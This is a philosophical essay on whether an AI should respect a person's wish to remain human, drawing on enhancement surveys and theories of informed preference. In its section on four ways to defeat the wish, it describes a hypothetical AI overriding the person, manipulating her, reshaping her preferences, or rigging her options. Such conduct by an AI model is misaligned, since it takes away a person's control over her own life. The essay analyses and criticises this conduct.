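# Whether an AI should respect the wish to remain human, and the problem of preference change

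## What is the wish to remain human, and how could an AI defeat it?

The wish to remain human is the wish to keep roughly the body, mental capacities and course of life that people have now. For most of history people had little reason to form this wish, because they had no alternative. Technologies now being researched or speculated about, such as anti-ageing drugs, brain-computer implants and the copying of minds into software, may one day provide alternatives. Some people look forward to these technologies and others don't want them. The philosophical problem arises with people who don't want to change but would be glad afterwards that they had. If an AI could foresee that they would be glad and could also bring about the change, it isn't obvious how it should treat their present wish.

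Suppose Ana rates her human life at 10 and a posthuman life at 2. An AI correctly predicts that, once changed, she would rate the posthuman life at 50 and a return to human life at 1. Whether or not she changes, she would prefer the life she has. These numbers are stipulated, and comparing them raises at least one difficulty, because a point on the later scale may not be worth as much as a point on the earlier one. A change that only made Ana give higher ratings could also produce a 50.

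### Preferences, interests and posthumans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. Someone who stayed flesh and blood but lived five hundred years in full health would qualify.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The preferences a person shows in her choices, states when asked, and holds on reflection can differ. An informed preference is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, though philosophers differ on the exact definition. Her real interests are what is good for her, which may match neither what she wants now nor what she would come to want. The posthuman life might be in Ana's interests although she would never choose it, or it might not be, even once she rates it at 50.

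A preference change is a change in what someone wants for its own sake, rather than in her beliefs about how to get it. Research on longevity shows how easy it is to confuse the two. *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of longevity treatments, describes a study by Donner and colleagues in which 65.3% of participants, with no guarantee of health, preferred to limit their lives to 85 years. When the researchers assured them of lasting physical and mental health, 79.7% wanted to live past 120. These people probably valued health all along, and their answers changed because the offer did. Part of Ana's move from 2 to 50 may likewise reflect her beliefs, if she now pictures the posthuman life wrongly. Her case is hard to the extent that the move reflects a change in what she wants for its own sake.

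### What "remain human" can mean

Someone who says she wants to remain human may have any of these in mind:

1. keeping a biological body;
2. keeping human capacities and human limits, ageing and forgetting included;
3. keeping her relationships and projects;
4. remaining the same person;
5. keeping the decision in her own hands, so that nobody else makes the change.

A proposed change can go against one of these wishes without going against the others. A cochlear implant puts electronics in the head but takes nothing else away. A drug that stopped ageing would leave the body wholly biological but remove one of the oldest limits on human life. Secretly curing someone's mild illness might go against only the wish to decide for oneself.

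Relationships complicate the wish to remain human because they depend on what other people do. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports a National Geographic poll of 1,000 US adults in which only 9% said they would leave their relationship for ten more healthy years. Twice as many would give up air travel. For a person with those priorities, remaining human may mainly mean staying among particular people. If those people all took the upgrade, staying as she is would mean losing what she hoped to keep.

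Mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, ends the biological body, but people disagree about whether it also ends the person. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a study of attempts to preserve people for later revival, cites a survey of philosophers on the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a body and builds a replica elsewhere. Of those philosophers, 40.1% considered stepping in to be death and 35.2% considered it survival. In another survey, only about half of cryonicists, who favour preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them, felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. If the change kills Ana, the 50 is someone else's rating and tells us nothing about her life, so the case assumes that she survives.

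### What people say they want

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, which draws on a 2021 survey, provides the most detailed American evidence on brain implants. If a chip that let them process information better were available, 78% of respondents would not want it and 20% would. Asked to choose between two statements, 63% said that widespread use of such chips "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", while 35% saw it as one more case of humans trying to better themselves. But 77% favoured using implants to restore movement to people with paralysis. Most of the resistance is therefore to going beyond ordinary human capacities, rather than to implants themselves.

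Control also matters to people, though it is easy to overstate how much. In Pew's survey, 59% said widespread use of brain chips would be "more acceptable" if people could turn them off, which a person can say while still wanting no chip herself. Fortune's report on the survey, *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022), gives the sample as 10,260 adults and overstates this finding, claiming that six in ten would consider an implant if they could switch it on and off.

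Opinion varies a good deal by country. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov poll that asked people in 17 markets, with 500 to 2,002 respondents in each, whether they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain. Overall, one in five said they would. The share was 11% in both the United States and Britain and 38% in India, where the sample was urban. Surprisingly, fewer Americans would "consider" a chip in this poll than "wanted" one in Pew's. Pew's question named a benefit, which may account for some of the gap.

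Answers to questions about longer life depend even more on the wording. In 2013 Pew Research Center asked about treatments that would let people live dramatically longer, to 120 and beyond; 56% would not want them, although 68% thought that most other people would. GMA Network reports that the sample was 2,012 people, 38% of whom would accept treatment. For *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 8,750 adults a more open question: "If you had a choice, what age would you want to live until?" The average answer was 91, and 29% hoped to reach 100. Futurism reports that when researchers asked roughly 900 adults about a pill that would let them live forever at their current age, 33% would take it, 42% would not and 25% were unsure. Yet 61% in the National Geographic poll would pause their biological age at a year of their choosing, an offer that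 also stops ageing but does not include the word "forever".

People most firmly oppose uploading and merging. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports on a US survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, in which 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers and 71% supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". The survey asked what society should allow, so a person who supports a ban might still be privately tempted. Religion and a sense of purpose appear to play a part. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of moral attitudes to uploading, the most hesitant participants believed in an afterlife and felt most strongly that they mattered as individuals.

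In all these questions, people judge from their current point of view and are not told that they would be glad afterwards. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that Ana's 10 and 2 are a common pattern, but no evidence about how people would weigh her 50 and 1.

### The dispute over merging with machines

The best-known advocate of changing is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argued that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that humans and superhuman AI should therefore become one team. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario" and said it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to combine biological and artificial intelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*.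 OpenAI joined a funding round for the company in January 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at about $250 million. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk has said that he founded his implant company, Neuralink, to help humanity merge with AI.

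Altman's argument for merging is about survival. He does not claim that people would enjoy the merged life or, as transhumanist philosophers do, that those who refuse it are confused about their own good. Critics can therefore challenge his argument without settling anything about well-being, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Alexander writes that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but that the human now adds nothing. He expects the same of human-AI hybrids, and also doubts that a brain rewired throughout would still be yours. The chess example is a strong objection to the hope that merging will keep humans competitive, but a weaker one to Altman's hope for a team whose members care about one another, which depends more on shared aims than on skill.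 But it is hard to see why sharing aims would require electrodes in the brain.

Other critics object to the outcome itself. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* separates technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" from those that would replace the human condition with another, and accuses Altman and his peers of planning the replacement whether or not the public wants it. The article also quotes a May post in which Altman said his company wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, wrote of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opposes technologists who would hand the world to machines, but also finds an answer like the Pope's insufficient, because "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming, for example,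 changed human jaws long before algorithms began to change attention. This is a fair objection to treating present humanity as sacred, but it has less force against Ana, who makes no claim about the species and says only what she wants for herself.

### Why a forecast of approval can count as a reason

An optimising AI takes the action whose predicted results score highest on some objective. It needs a set of possible actions, a model that predicts the results of each, and a rule that scores those predictions.

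Suppose Ana's AI has a benevolent objective, which is to maximise the sum of her own yearly ratings of her life. She would rate her life at 10 points a year if left alone and 50 if changed. Suppose she resists, and her fear and struggle subtract 200 points, as much as twenty years of her present life would add. The change gains 40 points a year, so it makes up the loss in five years, and every year after that counts in its favour. The AI counts Ana's wish to remain human only as part of this one-time loss, because she no longer has the wish once she is changed.

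Scoring Ana's approval instead of her happiness would not protect her. She would prefer her life to the alternative by 8 points if left alone and by 49 if changed, so changing her would still score higher. The result reverses only if the objective scores every outcome by the ratings she holds today, which gives 10 for leaving her alone and 2 for changing her. All these objectives use the same forecast, but they differ in whether they count ratings that the action itself would create.

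Social media feeds are a crude, everyday version of this problem. In *The Merge*, Altman described algorithms that optimise for what their creators specify, in ways no human could work out, and admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made an effort to resist. This is one user's experience, and a feed does not score anyone's life as a whole, but a feed that selects posts by how people react to them also helps shape those people.

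### Four ways to defeat the wish

The bluntest way for an AI to defeat the wish is to override it by changing Ana while she is still objecting. In that case, there is at least an identifiable moment at which she refused.

Or the AI could persuade her. She might have little to complain of if it told her true things she had not known, but she would have more if it used flattery, selective evidence or sheer persistence. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, a poll that Elon University ran in May 2026, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 22% of American chatbot users had already felt manipulated by one. Feeling manipulated doesn't prove that they were, and the figure leaves out anyone who was manipulated without noticing.

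Third, an AI could alter Ana so that she loses the wish, and only then offer her the posthuman life. An implant might dull her attachment to ordinary things, or a companion program might wear it away over years. She would then accept the offer sincerely. A rule against acting contrary to a person's present preferences would permit the offer. It would forbid the earlier alteration only if Ana also had a preference about what she goes on wanting, and if the AI counted that preference.

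Finally, the AI could leave Ana's values unchanged and arrange the world so that acting on them makes her life worse. In a TED 2026 talk excerpted by SoylentNews (2026), D. Scott Phoenix described how this might happen without anyone planning it. A colleague will get the brain chip first, he said, and "you'll hold out for a while", as people did with smartphones, but not for good. Six in ten of Pew Research Center's respondents likewise thought that most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread, and some American states have already barred employers from requiring them. Suppose that Ana's employer wants her to get the chip and her friends now converse in ways she can't follow, so that the value of her human life falls from 10 to 1.5. She now chooses the posthuman life, which she rates at 2. Her values haven't changed, and by her own reckoning she is 8 points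 worse off than when she started. A system that inferred her preferences from her choices would conclude that she had wanted to be posthuman.

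## What makes a preference informed?

A system that infers what people want from what they choose can go wrong even when nobody has rigged their options, because people choose in a hurry, on false beliefs, or without having heard of something they would have liked better. The economist John Harsanyi's 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes Ron, a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Ron wants to get well but is mistaken about how, so B is plainly not good for him.

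Ignorance of alternatives is harder to spot, because it needn't involve any false belief. Harsanyi's habitual coffee drinker is right that coffee satisfies him every morning, but he hasn't tried most of the alternatives, so he can't tell whether coffee is the best of them. This hardly matters with drinks, since a better one would add little to his life and the habit saves him time. Ana could lose a great deal through the same ignorance, because she gives posthuman life a 2 without any experience of it, while her 10 for human life is based on long experience.

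People's behaviour can also differ from what they want on reflection. Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, decides after much soul-searching to quit, but still lights up whenever he feels the urge. His behaviour suggests that he prefers to smoke, but Harsanyi thinks his real preference is to quit, so long as he shows that he means it, for instance by seeking medical help. Harsanyi also discounts preferences that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. Someone might want to remain human, or to stop being human, mostly because her friends do.

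Philosophers have tried to repair these faults with full-information theories, on which a person's good depends on her informed preferences rather than her actual ones. These theories let us criticise someone's wants without appealing to anyone else's values. In an earlier paper, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi calls the underlying principle "preference autonomy": the final test of what is good for an individual must be that individual's own preferences. On this principle, if we say that someone wants something that is bad for him, we must mean that it conflicts with his deeper preferences.

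### Five definitions

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the formula from which the later ones descend. It defines a person's future good as what she would now desire, on balance, if she accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to her and could adequately imagine them now. He was trying to deal with conduct that changes people's desires, so that they come to want a lesser good more than a greater one. A man might never wake from that condition and live until death "the life of a contented pig". Judged by what he wants afterwards, all would have gone well. The formula avoids this conclusion by relying on what he would want beforehand if he fully foresaw that life, although Sidgwick found the hypothetical rather elaborate.

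Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced imagination with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it bears on what she wants. Nobody may use prestige, loaded language or rewards to influence her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure or if the procedure would produce it. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only the "established facts", whereas Sidgwick and Peter Railton require perfect or full information. This difference matters a lot for Ana, because science has established almost nothing about what posthuman life would be like.

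Harsanyi's version separates manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person shows in behaviour, including any that rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. True preferences are those the person would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Ron's manifest preference is for B and his true preference is for A.

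In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, David Lewis (1989) defines values as roughly "what we are disposed to value" under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it. So something is a value for Ana exactly when she would want to want it if she were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as she could. This fits people who wish they had different desires. Harsanyi describes a lonely man who realises his life would be richer if he cared about other people for their own sake, and sets out to become someone who does. He doesn't yet want friendship in that way, but he wants to want it. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) applies Lewis's definition to posthuman goods, which he thinks may already be values for people who don't want them.

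Railton's 1986 definition says that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, making no errors of thought and no mistakes about the means to his ends. A person's good therefore depends on what an idealised version of him would want his actual self to want or pursue.

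Several of these definitions refer explicitly to the present. Sidgwick asks what the person would *now* desire. Harsanyi's 1992 version counts only present informed preferences, and he claims this as an advantage because it avoids the difficulties Brandt had raised about desires changing over time. On these definitions, the AI's forecast of a 50 is one of the facts Ana should know, but it doesn't replace her judgement. Suppose she learned everything relevant, including the forecast, and her present rating of posthuman life rose from 2 to 7. Her wish to remain human, still at 10, would then be an informed preference even though the forecast was correct. If the rating rose to 12, the informed preference would be to change.

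### Why the informed self only gives advice

Knowing facts about a life may not be enough to judge it. At one stage of building up the theory in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) supposes that the informed person has experienced every life open to her, because only someone who lives through a thing knows what effect it has on her. This creates a new problem, because experience can change what a person enjoys. For example, an uneducated labourer's informed counterpart might have learned mathematics and come to love proving difficult theorems. The counterpart would happily choose an afternoon of mathematics for himself, but the labourer would be miserable spending an afternoon that way.

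Railton's definition avoids this result because the counterpart asks what he would want himself to want in the labourer's position, with the labourer's knowledge and tastes, rather than what he wants for himself. Similarly, a fully informed Ana might delight in thoughts that no human brain could understand, and still not want the actual Ana to waste her life trying to understand them. She might also recommend posthuman life, since the change would give Ana the tastes to enjoy it. But that recommendation needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the informed Ana's judgment that she would enjoy posthuman life herself.

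An adviser must have vivid knowledge of both lives to meet Railton's standard. The later Ana, who has gone through the change and rates her life at 50, may therefore not be the informed Ana. She knows what posthuman life is like, but she may have forgotten what made human life worth 10 to her, or lost the ability to feel it. Her rating of 1 for going back would fit that loss as well as it would fit a discovery that human life is worth little.

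Railton leaves open what standards the adviser should apply. Shemmer points out that people often want things for others without wanting what is good for them. For example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but for John's own sake. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self, we would suspect malice. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would fix this, but benevolence means aiming at a person's well-being, which is what the definition is supposed to explain.

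So Shemmer proposes a weaker requirement. The actual person must in principle be able to reasonably accept the advice, which means that someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. He gives the example of a religious conversion that full information permits but doesn't require. The informed self converts and wants his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert merely because he was told to. Shemmer concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for a person depends on what it could reliably convey to her. He counts this against the theory, because we ordinarily think a person's good can include things an adviser couldn't convey. On this reading, if the best things in posthuman life can't be explained to Ana, they aren't part of her good, however good they are for the beings who have them.

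### Can one adviser know both lives?

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) begins with choices such as that between a religious life and a secular one. Whichever a person chooses, she will come to value some of what she finds there. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream flavor. Eating licorice ice cream leaves you with the same tastes you would have had after eating peach. But someone who could become either closely attuned to other people or determinedly oblivious to them is deciding which sensibilities to develop, and appreciating each life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

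In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel also concludes that such accounts are unworkable, by asking how the adviser would acquire her knowledge. Reports about a life are not enough if living it reveals things that no report contains, so she has to live the lives herself. She either remembers each one as she goes on to the next (the serial model) or forgets each one and recovers all the memories at the end (the amnesia model). *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, covers these options and the replies to them.

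Under the serial model, Ana's adviser lives both lives, one after the other. If she lives the posthuman life first, she starts the human life with five hundred years of memories, so she can't find out what it is like to fall in love for the first time, or to be forty and know of no other way to live. If she lives the human life first, she starts the posthuman life remembering a complete human death, which the real Ana wouldn't. In either order, the second life she samples differs from the one Ana would live.

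In the amnesia model, the adviser lives the human life knowing nothing of the posthuman one, forgets it, lives the posthuman life, and then remembers both. This keeps each life from influencing her experience of the other, but her memories still conflict. From inside the human life, the posthuman one looked like a 2, and from inside the posthuman life, going back looked like a 1. She needs a standpoint from which to weigh these ratings. If she uses the human or the posthuman standpoint, she has settled the matter in advance. If she develops a third outlook under the strain of holding both sets of memories, it isn't clear why Ana should care about it. Sobel suggests that the adviser might go mad, or find her limited actual self so pathetic that she wished her dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, which is fair if the judge is a calculating procedure. But on Railton's theory the judge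 has to be a version of the person, and people do recoil from the thought of living with severely reduced capacities.

Defenders have several replies. Norlin observes that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests lowering the standard, so that a person needs to know only what she is capable of knowing, and Murphy agrees that a more modest information condition might escape the objection. But if the facts that count are those known to the science of a person's day, then what is good for her depends on the date, which Don Loeb (1995) finds implausible. Ana's interests would change with each new paper on brain implants, even if she never got an implant.

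Another reply is that Sobel demands too much precision. Gwern argues that any moral theory can be made to fail by requiring its judge never to err, and that a judge who is allowed mistakes can manage with incomplete knowledge. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern summarises, proposes comparing lives in pairs, with points to break ties. He defends the roughness of the results by noting that people can't compare ice cream flavours perfectly either. This is a poor example, because the chooser's tastes don't change in the ice cream case. Anton Tupa's reply is more promising. He doubts that knowing what an experience is like tells anyone much about its value, and thinks the adviser could judge a life from true statements about it without adopting its point of view. This seems right for much of what Ana cares about, such as whether her friends would still be part of her life, which she can learn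 by being told.

One could also accept that some lives cannot be ranked. One reader of Gwern's outline suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others life B, then neither is better for her. This is plausible for a choice between a life in art and a life in business. If it were also true of the choice between human and posthuman life, an AI could not justify changing Ana by saying that her informed self would choose it, nor could Ana say that her informed self would refuse. The objections don't affect Ron's case, since no one needs to live two lives to compare two medicines. They are strongest when the options would turn the chooser into different sorts of person, as Ana's would.

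### The same facts in a different order

Even if Ana needs only statements, somebody still has to choose them. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argued that there are many ways to represent the same facts and that they can move a person to want different things. Vividness doesn't determine which representation to use. A patient who watches a vivid, accurate film of the operation she needs may refuse it, while an equally vivid and accurate film of her recovery might make her consent at once.

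An honest adviser could tell Ana first about the four hundred extra years of health and then that her sister won't be coming, or she could start with the sister. Brandt's ban on loaded language wouldn't settle which order is right, and neither would a demand for all the facts, since the same facts can be given in either order. If Ana's preference depends on the order, full information hasn't given her a single informed preference.

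The natural fix is to present the facts in many ways and count only the preferences that stay the same each time. This gives a definite answer only for people whose preferences are robust. That limit is a real problem for a theory meant to define every person's good, but a smaller one for an adviser who only wants to know whether Ana's wish rests on a misunderstanding.

### When informing a person changes her

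Any definition of the form "what she would want if she were informed" runs a risk that Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in 1978. Making the "if" part true may change what we are trying to measure. The philosopher C. B. Martin described a device that makes a dead wire live the moment anything touches it, so current would flow if someone touched the wire, even though it is dead until then. Information can cause the same problem. A fully informed person has no use for a guidebook, so if Ana's good were whatever her informed self wanted for herself, learning more could never be good for Ana. Railton's version avoids this problem because the informed Ana would want the uninformed Ana to read the guidebook.

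*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* sets out Lewis's repair for the physical cases, which is to ask what the object would do if it underwent the test while keeping the intrinsic property it had at the start. For Ana, the question becomes what she would want if she learned the facts while keeping her original values. This works when someone can learn the facts without changing their values, as Ron can. It fails if appreciating the posthuman life requires new emotional capacities, because someone with new emotions will care about new things.

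Loeb argues that the problem with full-information theories lies in what makes them appealing. They combine the intuition that a person's good must connect with what moves her and the intuition that we should ignore motives she has only because she misunderstands the facts. This combination depends on a sense that we can improve our beliefs without changing our motives. Loeb argues that no single theory can satisfy both intuitions. The further we idealise Ana's knowledge, the less reason we have to think that the resulting motives are hers.

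Ana might then refuse to listen. Rosati argues that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants, and Norlin compares her to a chocolate-hater who hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the pie. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motives include her ideals about what sort of person to be, so an adviser who shares those ideals can address her concerns. Sarch (2010) instead examines five arguments from Rosati for the view that a thing can be good for someone only if she is capable of caring about it, and finds that they all fail. If he is right, Ana's indifference to posthuman goods doesn't settle whether they would be good for her. But the ideal-adviser theory was attractive because it was supposed to derive her good from her own concerns.

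David Enoch doubts that there is any reason to idealise preferences. In a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, he compares them to a watch. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If it did, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to check. Likewise, if things are good for Ana because she wants them, it's hard to see what correcting her wants could achieve. Ron's case suggests an answer, because he wants to get well and his preference for B is wrong by that standard, which he already holds. This justifies giving people information that shows them an option isn't what they took it to be, but not using information, or anything else, to give someone new basic aims and then calling the result what she really wanted.

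### What hedonism and objective lists imply

These difficulties have led some philosophers to define a person's good without reference to her preferences. Hedonists hold that a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If Ana's 50 reflects more pleasure than her 10, then on this view the change is good for her, and her wish to remain human matters only because overriding it would distress her. In principle, hedonism also avoids the puzzle about viewpoints, because Ana's good depends on her feelings and not on whether the earlier or the later Ana approves.

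Harsanyi objects that people want more than feelings. They want real success and real love, and would refuse a "fool's paradise" even if they could never tell the difference. Parents also make sacrifices for their children's happiness rather than their own. A hedonist can accept that people don't always pursue their own pleasure, because his claim is about what is good for people, not what motivates them. The fool's paradise is harder for him to answer. If an AI could raise Ana's pleasure to any level by stimulating her brain while she believed she was leading a splendid life, he would have to call that an excellent outcome for her.

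On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Harsanyi's list of people's basic desires, which expands one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, includes health, friendship, knowledge, beauty, worthwhile accomplishment and the freedom to control one's own life. Tim Scanlon thinks that people desire such things because they see that they are good. Harsanyi thinks that they are good because people desire them. He argues that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy company, even if they understood how useful allies are.

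On Scanlon's view, Ana's wish could be mistaken even if she knew everything relevant, because she might be turning down a great deal of knowledge and accomplishment. Her later approval could be mistaken too. If posthuman Ana had no friends and didn't miss them, she might still have lost something, despite her 50. If the list of goods includes control over one's own life, the wish itself has some weight, since changing her against her will takes that control away. It also matters whether the same list applies before and after the change. If Harsanyi is right about solitary creatures, changing Ana's nature could change what is good for her, and we couldn't use a list drawn up for humans to judge how well her new life was going.

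Desire theorists resist objective lists of goods because of the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life shouldn't be wholly alien to her own (*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*). The purest form of this idea is that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is satisfied with it overall. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that life-satisfaction theories are desire theories about one's life as a whole, and that only they let individuals decide what makes their lives go well, but it rejects them as implausible. These theories fit Ana's ratings best, but her ratings before and after the change are incompatible, so letting her decide doesn't yet tell us which rating to use.

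### A test for Ana's wish

The definitions suggest how to find out what, if anything, Ana's present preference is missing, but none of them gives an AI a way to look up her informed preference.

A person who wishes to remain human should first hear what ceasing to be human would do to her body, her memory and her relationships, how sure anyone is of this, and that the AI expects her to be glad of the change afterwards. She should hear this more than once, sometimes with the losses first and sometimes with the gains. If her preference shifts to the same answer each time, she had lacked facts. If her answer keeps changing with the presentation, she has no settled informed preference yet, and an AI shouldn't choose the presentation that gets the answer it predicts she will later endorse.

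Even if the facts don't change her preference, she may still lack experience, like someone with good hearing who has never been to an opera. She may be able to gain some by trying part of the posthuman life with the capacities she has, and then coming back. For example, she might borrow a memory aid for a month, return it, and say what she thinks once any craving for it has passed. The delay matters because an addict also wants more at the end of the month. If she then prefers the aid for reasons she would have recognised beforehand, such as being able to follow her friends' conversations, the trial has informed her. If the month has also given her new basic aims, it was what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, and her new preference can't simply count as a correction of the old one.

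Finally, she may lack the capacity to appreciate what is on offer. Bostrom gives the example of a 200-dimensional sphere, which no human can visualise, even with a patient teacher. If the best posthuman goods are like that, she can't sample them while remaining as she is, but she can hear testimony from people who have made the change. Their testimony would count for something if they could still explain what they used to love about human life, and if they were glad of the change for reasons that Ana, or someone she trusts, could follow, but it would count for little if they could only report a higher rating. If the testimony doesn't persuade her, her wish to remain human is as well informed as a human's wish can be. Calling it uninformed would fault her for lacking something that only the disputed change could give her.

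## Is the wish to remain human a mistake?

Even the best-informed human wish can be mistaken if the reasons against it are beyond human understanding. Bostrom's case for posthuman life begins with this possibility. He thinks people's current values may already include posthuman goods, so he doesn't ask them to adopt a posthuman's values instead. If he is right, Ana's wish to remain human could be mistaken by her own standards.

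### Posthuman goods as present values

*Transhumanist Values* relies on Lewis's theory of value. Applied to Ana, Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is a value for Ana if and only if she would want to want it under Lewis's ideal conditions, which are perfect acquaintance with it and clear thinking.
2. Humans lack the capacities they would need to become perfectly acquainted with some posthuman ways of living.
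3. So such a way of living could be a value for Ana now, even if she doesn't want it or want to want it.
4. Posthumans could live in far more ways than humans can, and Ana would probably want to want some of these under the ideal conditions.
5. So some posthuman ways of living are probably values for Ana now, because of dispositions she already has.
6. People have a reason to explore what may be of great value to them.
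7. So Ana has a reason to explore posthuman life.

The first three steps show only that posthuman life could be a value for Ana. The same is true of any life she can't imagine, including ones she would detest. The argument therefore depends on step 4, which is stronger than Bostrom's claim that some posthuman values "may well be" of this sort.

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) supports something like step 4 with a story about a tribe in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and suggests that such a vast country probably holds great riches. This is a reasonable inference for the tribe, which would want the same things from the new land as from the old, such as food and timber. The inference is weaker for ways of living, because some of them may be very good only for creatures with other concerns. Bostrom also accepts that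 the larger space of possible lives includes some worse than any human has led. Its size gives Ana a reason to explore it, but little reason to think that any particular posthuman life would suit her.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects that the argument can also imply that people have values they plainly don't have. In one of Agar's examples, which Vaccari reports in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, posthumans have a keener sense of smell that lets them savour dog excrement, and it would be odd to say that we already value this. A defender can reply that Ana might become acquainted with the pleasure and still not want to want it. But she would need a different nose and a partly different brain to experience it, and it would then be hard to tell whether her answer revealed her old dispositions or her new ones. So Ana can't use the argument to work out which posthuman goods she already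 values.

### Asking the people who know most

Bostrom also looks for evidence among people who already have an unusual amount of what posthumans would have more of, such as long life or musical talent. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% would not accept even a slightly shorter life in exchange for excellent health. The people who spoke for these patients had expected them to give up more time. From his own observation, Bostrom adds that gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve their musical ability as people with no ear for music. If people with the most of a capacity still want more, it would be strange for extra capacity to lose its value exactly at the human maximum.

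He admits some weaknesses in this evidence. An irrational fear of death could distort the judgement of the very old, and musicians may have become good because they cared more about music to begin with. He calls the argument defeasible, meaning further information could overturn it.

His comparison with paraplegia shows a further limit. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. This is a good reason for able-bodied people to think better of life with paraplegia, but nobody treats it as a reason to become paraplegic. Similarly, the testimony of contented posthumans could show that Ana's 2 is too low without showing that she should exchange her life for theirs. The elderly patients likewise wanted to continue the lives they had.

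### Improving a life by small steps

Bostrom's most persuasive device is a story in which someone, say, Ana, becomes posthuman gradually, with no obvious place to stop. Her bad knee heals, she concentrates more easily, and she hears structure in music that she used to miss. Instead of watching television for four hours a day, she plays the saxophone in a jazz band and starts a novel. On her 170th birthday, she feels stronger than ever, has invented new art forms, and talks with her friends in a language that expresses thoughts no unenhanced human could have.

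Bostrom claims that the early steps improve a life "by any reasonable criteria". But during these steps the person also stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones to discuss things that now seem more significant than football. The old friends might not call this an improvement. If remaining human, for Ana, means staying among particular people, she loses some of what she wanted to keep before she exceeds any human limit.

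Suppose there are thirty steps and Ana welcomes each one when she reaches it. She might still reject all thirty if offered them together at the start, because her values may change between the first step and the last. Today she might want a better memory. A later Ana, changed by that memory and much else, might be happy to drop her old friends. Today's Ana could reasonably turn down the whole package. The story should persuade her only if the later steps serve aims she has now, such as understanding music or staying well enough to finish a novel.

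### What the transhumanist thesis claims

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome basic human limits. Its opponents object to posthuman life for very different reasons, which Bostrom sorts into five levels:

- Level 0: It can't be done.
- Level 1: It would be too difficult, risky or expensive.
- Level 2: It would be too bad for society, for example because of inequality or conflict.
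- Level 3: Posthuman lives would be worse than human ones.
- Level 4: Posthuman lives might be as good or better, but humans couldn't benefit from becoming posthuman.

He sets aside levels 0 to 2 and argues only against levels 3 and 4. He claims only that, for most people now alive, there is some possible posthuman way of living that could be good for them to take up. This could be true even if some people would not benefit, some posthuman lives would benefit no one, and some attempts would turn out badly.

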